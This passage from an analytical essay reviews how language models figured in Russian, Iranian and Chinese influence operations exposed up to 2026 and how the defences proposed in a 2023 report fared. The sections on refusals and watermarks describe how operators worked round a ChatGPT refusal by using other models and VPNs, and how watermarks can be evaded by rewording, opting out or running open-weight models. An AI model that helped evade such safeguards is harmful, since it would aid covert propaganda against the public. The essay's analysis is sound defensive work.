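The 2023 report argued that language models would remove the need to plagiarise or to hire real people, practices that had put earlier Russian fronts at risk. Two Russian operations exposed in 2026 still used these practices.

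Dark Clark ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. A persona called "Mia Clark" appears to have controlled it. The centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, much as Peace Data had recruited freelancers in 2020. The centre's recruits produced most of its original content, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), and OpenAI called the centre the most complex front it had disrupted.

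The other case is the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel and an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked, all linked to the institute's supposed experts, were copies. One, on migration policy, appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the site, but OpenAI's models did not generate the site's articles. The institute disputed the press coverage, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the institute did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership.

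Both operators had ChatGPT and could have generated research papers, but they may have wanted things a model doesn't supply. Local employees can gather information in person and give an organisation a real presence, and a copied paper has the quality of genuine scholarship. Copying also takes less work than generating a draft and checking it. Goldstein and colleagues seem to have treated local hiring and copying mainly as ways to produce text, but they are also ways to look legitimate.

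The cases provide less evidence about whether the shortcuts still risk exposing an operation. The Latin American employees don't appear to have become suspicious, and OpenAI noticed the Burke Institute's plagiarism only after something else had led it to the site. Operators who did replace their writers with a model may also have escaped detection.

### Better English, but new clues

An Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed alongside Dark Clark gives the best support for the idea that AI makes propaganda more credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls it "Bogus Bylines". Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to refine long English articles about the US–Iran conflict and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles across about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. Linvill told NPR that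 AI had helped the operators write language that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. But one of the outlets was the community section of Daily Kos, where staff don't review posts before publication, and the GRU had placed articles by invented journalists years earlier without a language model.

The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. But an article on the institute's site that they wrote without ChatGPT called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. An associated Telegram channel promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". Mistakes like these gave earlier personas away, and a language model would probably have corrected them.

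Language models help foreign operators pass as native writers, as the report predicted. The report also predicted that this would make campaigns more persuasive, but no one has shown that it did so in real campaigns.

Better English hasn't kept these campaigns hidden, because investigators used other clues:

- OpenAI's investigation of the Burke Institute began with AI-generated social media posts and led from there to the website.
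- One of the Iranian journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", claimed to be an American freelancer. X's account information showed a connection through a West Asian version of its Android app, and Instagram's placed the account in Iran.
- In the tariff campaign, accounts created in late 2025 with few or no followers quoted the same post within hours of each other.
- The Wire by Acutus emailed loaded questions to someone and offered only a written interview. The recipient passed the email to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, an AI safety nonprofit, who ran it through a detection tool.

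Only the last of these depended on recognising machine-written text. The prediction that propaganda would become less discoverable was reasonable about copypasta, but it overlooked the fact that anyone who uses a commercial model gives its developer a record of the work, often including the instructions and the reports to superiors. The prediction looks mostly wrong for operators who use hosted models. Nobody knows whether it holds for those who run models themselves, because an operation that escaped discovery would be missing from the evidence.

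### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI rates campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Nimmo, now on OpenAI's investigations team, proposed in 2020. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform and doesn't reach beyond its own accounts. A Category 2 campaign either runs on several platforms without reaching real communities, or runs on one and does reach them. A Category 3 campaign reaches real communities on several platforms. In Category 4 the story reaches other media, such as newspapers, and in Category 5 celebrities or politicians amplify it. A Category 6 campaign provokes a policy response or a call for violence.

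| Operation | Activity | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese tariff campaign, 2026 | Comments and cartoons on X | 1 |
| Bogus Bylines, 2026 | Batches of social media comments | 2 |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Fake institute promoted on several platforms | Low 3 |
| Bogus Bylines, 2026 | Articles by invented journalists | 4 |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Front organisation, forgeries and planted stories | 5 |

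The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. The ratings can also be wrong when an operator fakes its success. In 2024 OpenAI put a Russian operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. After research by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, OpenAI acknowledged in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operation's 50 YouTube videos, with an AI newsreader, had about 255,000 views in total, and OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them more widely.

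Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI placed in Category 5. Its operators claimed that in May 2026 they had sent an email in the name of an education authority in Lima, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Like the Houston protests of 2016, the trick got real people to stage something others would react to. It needed only one plausible email, so the low cost of generating text can't explain much of its success.

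Across all 30 operations, OpenAI found that those which placed material in real media outlets tended to reach more people than those which relied on fake accounts. The operators of the Iranian campaign did both, and their articles reached more people than their comments. That fits the earlier finding that the size of the audience usually matters more than the quality of the message. It also suggests that language models may be most useful to propagandists for writing material that editors will publish.

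### Elections

The 2024 elections were the first large test of the fear that generative AI would flood politics with deception. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined cases from around the world collected by *WIRED* magazine. They found no intention to deceive in half of them, and judged that the makers of the rest could have produced similar content without AI at modest cost. They concluded that political misinformation was mainly a problem of demand for it, which AI had not created.

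The strongest reply is that a collection of known cases can't include text that nobody recognised as machine-written. Researchers can collect a fake video of a candidate, but they may never notice a thousand invented voters with different opinions and writing styles. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of coordinated personas that remember past conversations and adapt to the people they meet. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024. These are good reasons not to treat the 2024 elections as proof that the danger was exaggerated, but they are not evidence that such a network has changed a result. The documented campaigns suggest otherwise, since their operators had plenty of text and still struggled to find readers.

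## Which of the proposed defences were tried, and what did they achieve?

The 2023 report proposed 14 defences, eight of which concern building language models or getting access to them. Only four concern distribution, which has been the harder problem for most propagandists.

Goldstein and colleagues arranged their 14 defences along a kill chain, a list of the steps an attacker must complete, which shows a defender where to intervene. A propagandist needs a model that can write realistic text, reliable access to it, a way to distribute its output, and an audience that the output can influence. The authors put each defence through four tests:

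- Technical feasibility: does anyone know how to build it?
- Social feasibility: do laws, politics and incentives allow it, and can one organisation do it alone?
- Downside risk: what harm could the defence do, for example by encouraging censorship?
- Impact: how much would it reduce the threat?

Defences that do well on one test tend to do badly on another. For example, removing all machine-written text from the internet would have an enormous impact, but nobody can do it, while warning people about such text is easy but achieves much less. None of the 14 defences passed all four tests, and the authors did not recommend any particular one.

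| Stage | Defence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Make its output easier to detect | Some large developers now watermark text, mainly because of EU law |
| | Make it more factual | Improved, mostly for commercial reasons |
| | Seed the web with "radioactive" data, which leaves a detectable trace in models trained on it | No known large-scale attempt |
| | Restrict the collection of training data | No general limit; copyright and privacy disputes continue |
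| | Control AI hardware | US limits on chip exports to China since October 2022, revised several times |
| Access | Restrict how people use models | Common at commercial developers; unenforceable on privately run open-weight models |
| | Agree norms for releasing models | No common norm; developers still release strong open-weight models |
| | Close security holes | Continuing, but irrelevant to models anyone can download |
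| Distribution | Platforms and AI developers cooperate to identify AI content | Case by case |
| | Require proof that a person is posting | Some services offer checks; no general requirement |
| | Protect public consultations | Piecemeal |
| | Adopt provenance standards | Spreading for images and other files; weak for plain text |
| Belief | Teach media literacy | Promising experiments, little evidence from real campaigns |
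| | Give readers AI tools | Chatbots that search and cite sources are common; effect on propaganda unknown |

More factual models would probably do little to stop propagandists. Goldstein and colleagues warned that a truthful model might be more persuasive and could still write slanted text. The later finding that chatbots persuade best when told to supply facts partly supports their warning. Media literacy looks more promising in the experiments that warned participants about AI persuasion, although the researchers could make sure everyone saw the warning, which would be harder outside an experiment.

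### A refusal and what followed

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can ask customers what they want it for, admit only trusted institutions, limit how much each person generates, or block certain requests. OpenAI once made customers declare their purposes but replaced this with a faster, more automated sign-up before the report appeared. Goldstein and colleagues called usage restrictions a collective action problem, because they work only if enough developers adopt them and each developer can win customers by being less strict.

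OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a good test of model refusals. In mid-October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. She had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The draft plan had six parts, including complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents and posts accusing her of far-right sympathies.

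At the end of the month the user returned to ask ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. Five of the six parts had gone ahead. OpenAI found matching posts on X, YouTube, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, none of which appeared to come from OpenAI's models.

The campaign attracted almost no attention. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably doesn't explain this, because the Chinese tariff campaign did use ChatGPT and did no better. The user said that platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days, which may have hurt it more. The refusal may have made the operation's writing worse, since its first hashtag was in awkward Japanese and a more idiomatic version appeared in November.

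Refusals also depend on the model detecting what a request is for. In the data-centre campaign, OpenAI's models refused to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying but wrote comments about electricity prices that looked like ordinary political opinions.

Operators have many other models to choose from. The user who targeted Takaichi claimed that police teams in one province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, though OpenAI could not confirm it. An operator of a pro-Russian campaign in Africa used Google's Gemini alongside ChatGPT. In October 2025 OpenAI said it was increasingly finding operators who appeared to use several models. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best commercial ones, which should matter little for short political comments. Musser's cost estimates had suggested that a good open-weight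 model would limit how much monitoring could cost a propagandist.

Even so, operators in China, whom OpenAI bars from ChatGPT, kept using VPNs to reach it. OpenAI could not say why the people behind the two campaigns it exposed in June 2026 preferred an American model, but convenience seems a likely reason.

While they keep doing this, developers can learn a lot from them. The user who came back after the refusal also said that 300 people in one province worked on influence operations, and that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts had received more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI could not verify all of the user's figures. Still, in this case controlled access seems to have been more useful for finding out about an operation than for preventing it.

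### Why short posts are hard to mark

In January 2023, the month the report appeared, OpenAI released a classifier, a model trained on examples to tell AI-written text from human writing. In OpenAI's tests it caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and it was especially unreliable on passages under 1,000 characters. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

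A watermark works differently, because the developer deliberately puts a pattern into the text. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic's version for Claude uses a secret mathematical key to influence which word the model picks when several would fit equally well. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software with the key can test whether the word choices follow it.

A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key marks half of the possible words at each point as "favoured", and a watermarked model picks favoured words 65% of the time. A human writer who doesn't know the key will pick them about 50% of the time. The detector counts the favoured words and flags the text if human writing would reach that count at most 1% of the time.

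- In a 200-word article, the alarm needs 117 favoured words. The model produces 130 on average, so the detector catches about 98% of its articles.
- In a 20-word post, the alarm needs 16 favoured words. The model produces 13 on average, so the detector catches only about 12% of its posts.

Real text is harder to watermark, because names, quotations and set phrases leave the model little choice of words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (about 150 words) with a target of 1% false alarms, and that changing a quarter of the words reduces this to 17%. An operator could make such changes by hand or with a second model. Some operators already try to hide their use of AI. The pro-Russian operator in Africa asked ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, and one article appeared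 garbled on a Ghanaian website because someone had deleted them.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high for automatic removal. If a platform checked a million long posts, of which 1,000 came from a propagandist's watermarked model and the rest from people, it would correctly flag about 800 and wrongly flag almost 10,000. Many AI-written posts would also be harmless. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that Claude's watermark can appear in text that a person wrote and only asked Claude to proofread. A watermark is therefore better suited to checking batches of posts that investigators already suspect, much as Goldstein and colleagues expected.

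Developers also had commercial reasons not to watermark text. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had an effective text watermark but had not released it. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users had said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. Goldstein and colleagues had described the same collective action problem for usage restrictions, and they expected it to affect detectable models too.

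EU law has since pushed several large developers to act together. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, explains that Anthropic announced its watermark alongside similar moves by other signatories of the same EU code of practice. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that OpenAI is applying its system, textGrain, to ChatGPT for eligible users in the EU, while API customers can choose whether to turn it on.

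Propagandists can therefore avoid the watermark in several ways. An operator who already uses a VPN could presumably appear to be outside the EU. An API customer can leave the watermark off, and so can anyone running an open-weight model, because they control the software that picks the words. According to Search Engine Journal, the code doesn't require watermarks on free-form text under 200 tokens, which exempts the short comments that many operators ask models to write. Watermarks are more promising for detecting long articles by invented journalists, but there seems to be no public case yet of a watermark exposing an influence operation.

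### Who shares information, and who stopped

Goldstein and colleagues proposed that AI developers keep their models' output so that platforms could send them suspicious posts to check. A match would link the accounts that posted a text to the user who generated it, and might lead to other accounts run by the same operator. The checks would not cover encrypted messages or platforms that refused to cooperate, and small edits could defeat a search for exact copies.

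OpenAI now does part of this work itself by searching online for its models' output. In the Rybar case, it found that six of the seven posts generated from a single request had appeared on six different X accounts. One post had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. Combining the two companies' information therefore revealed much more than the text alone could have.

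Cooperation is still patchy. OpenAI publishes its findings, and Bot Mutiny reports that it gave the relevant authorities information about both operations it exposed in October 2026. But X appears to have suspended the accounts in the tariff campaign independently of OpenAI's investigation. In February 2024, 20 technology companies promised to work together against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The agreement covered images, audio and video, but not text. Little is publicly known about what the companies tell each other.

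Meanwhile, some of the outside investigators have gone. In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding down the Stanford Internet Observatory, one of the three institutions behind the 2023 report. The university had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, a co-author. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, but said its founding grants would soon run out and its child safety work would continue. Critics blamed political pressure. Republicans in Congress and conservative litigants had accused the researchers of helping the government censor Americans, which the researchers denied, and the university had spent heavily on lawyers. Stanford complained that the lawsuits and investigations were chilling research.

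The US government also closed or cut back several units:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its authority. Republican critics said it had supported groups that tried to suppress conservative media.
- In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, citing more pressing priorities and a risk of politically motivated prosecutions.
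- In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the Global Engagement Center's successor, which he accused of censoring Americans.
- In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, whose work her office called redundant.

Democratic lawmakers and former officials argued that the closures would leave the country less able to detect Russian, Chinese and Iranian campaigns. The concern about censorship still deserves to be taken seriously, and Goldstein and colleagues listed censorship and politicisation among the risks of several defences. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the main case about officials pressing platforms to remove posts, the Supreme Court found that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether such pressure was lawful.

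But finding foreign operators is different from judging what Americans say, and the FBI did it well in two of the report's cases. It suspected "Alice Donovan" before the editors of CounterPunch did, and Facebook said an FBI tip had started its investigation of Peace Data. Outside investigators can also correct a developer's mistakes, as the French agency VIGINUM did when OpenAI overestimated Stop News. Goldstein and colleagues had called the American response "fractured" and wanted stronger links between companies, researchers and government, but the United States has since weakened the links that involve government and academic researchers.

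### Why plain text loses its record

Under a provenance standard, content carries a verifiable record of its origin and edits. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes software companies, hardware makers and publishers. A camera or editing program records when and how someone made a file, then adds a cryptographic signature. If anyone later alters the signed record, the signature no longer matches.

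A provenance record works reasonably well for a photograph, because people usually share the file itself, though they can still strip the record out. But when someone copies a paragraph from a signed document into a social media post, the record stays behind. Goldstein and colleagues thought that tracking text properly might require changes to HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Anthropic therefore uses C2PA records for files and watermarks for text, because a watermark can survive copying and some editing. But Claude's watermark carries no information about who used the model, so it can't replace a provenance record or identify a propagandist.

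Article 50 of the EU AI Act is the biggest legal test of these ideas. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-detectable form, as far as technically feasible. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but left the substance of the transparency duties unchanged. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers had until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market before August, according to Usercentrics' *The EU AI Act Deal*.

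Publishers must separately disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that a provider's invisible mark doesn't fulfil the publisher's duty to disclose.

A front outlet is unlikely to admit that a machine wrote its articles, and it could name an invented editor. The providers' duty is more useful because it doesn't rely on the propagandist's honesty. But EU law is hard to enforce against a Chinese police unit that runs Qwen on its own computers.

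### Outside the kill chain

Goldstein and colleagues acknowledged that their chain leaves out ways to change propagandists' intentions, such as international norms or threats of retaliation, and ways to limit the harm once a campaign has changed people's beliefs.

Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that states could agree not to use language models for propaganda and punish those that broke the agreement, and that marketing firms could refuse to sell such services. They pointed to norms that some scholars think have restrained the use of nuclear weapons, assassination and mercenaries. No comparable norm seems to have developed against AI propaganda, and contractors still run campaigns for government clients. Retaliation also has a poor record. In 2023 the US Department of Justice charged Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad, and OpenAI's 2026 reports describe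 similar harassment.

Dealing with harm after beliefs have changed takes different people. Someone who avoids condoms because of a rumour about AIDS needs a doctor they trust, whether or not anyone identifies who spread the rumour.

Some campaigns also do harm without persuading anyone. The user who targeted Takaichi claimed that operators had provoked a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies. By November 2025, X had restricted his account, and searches for his name brought up impostors, though OpenAI could not confirm that the reports were the cause.
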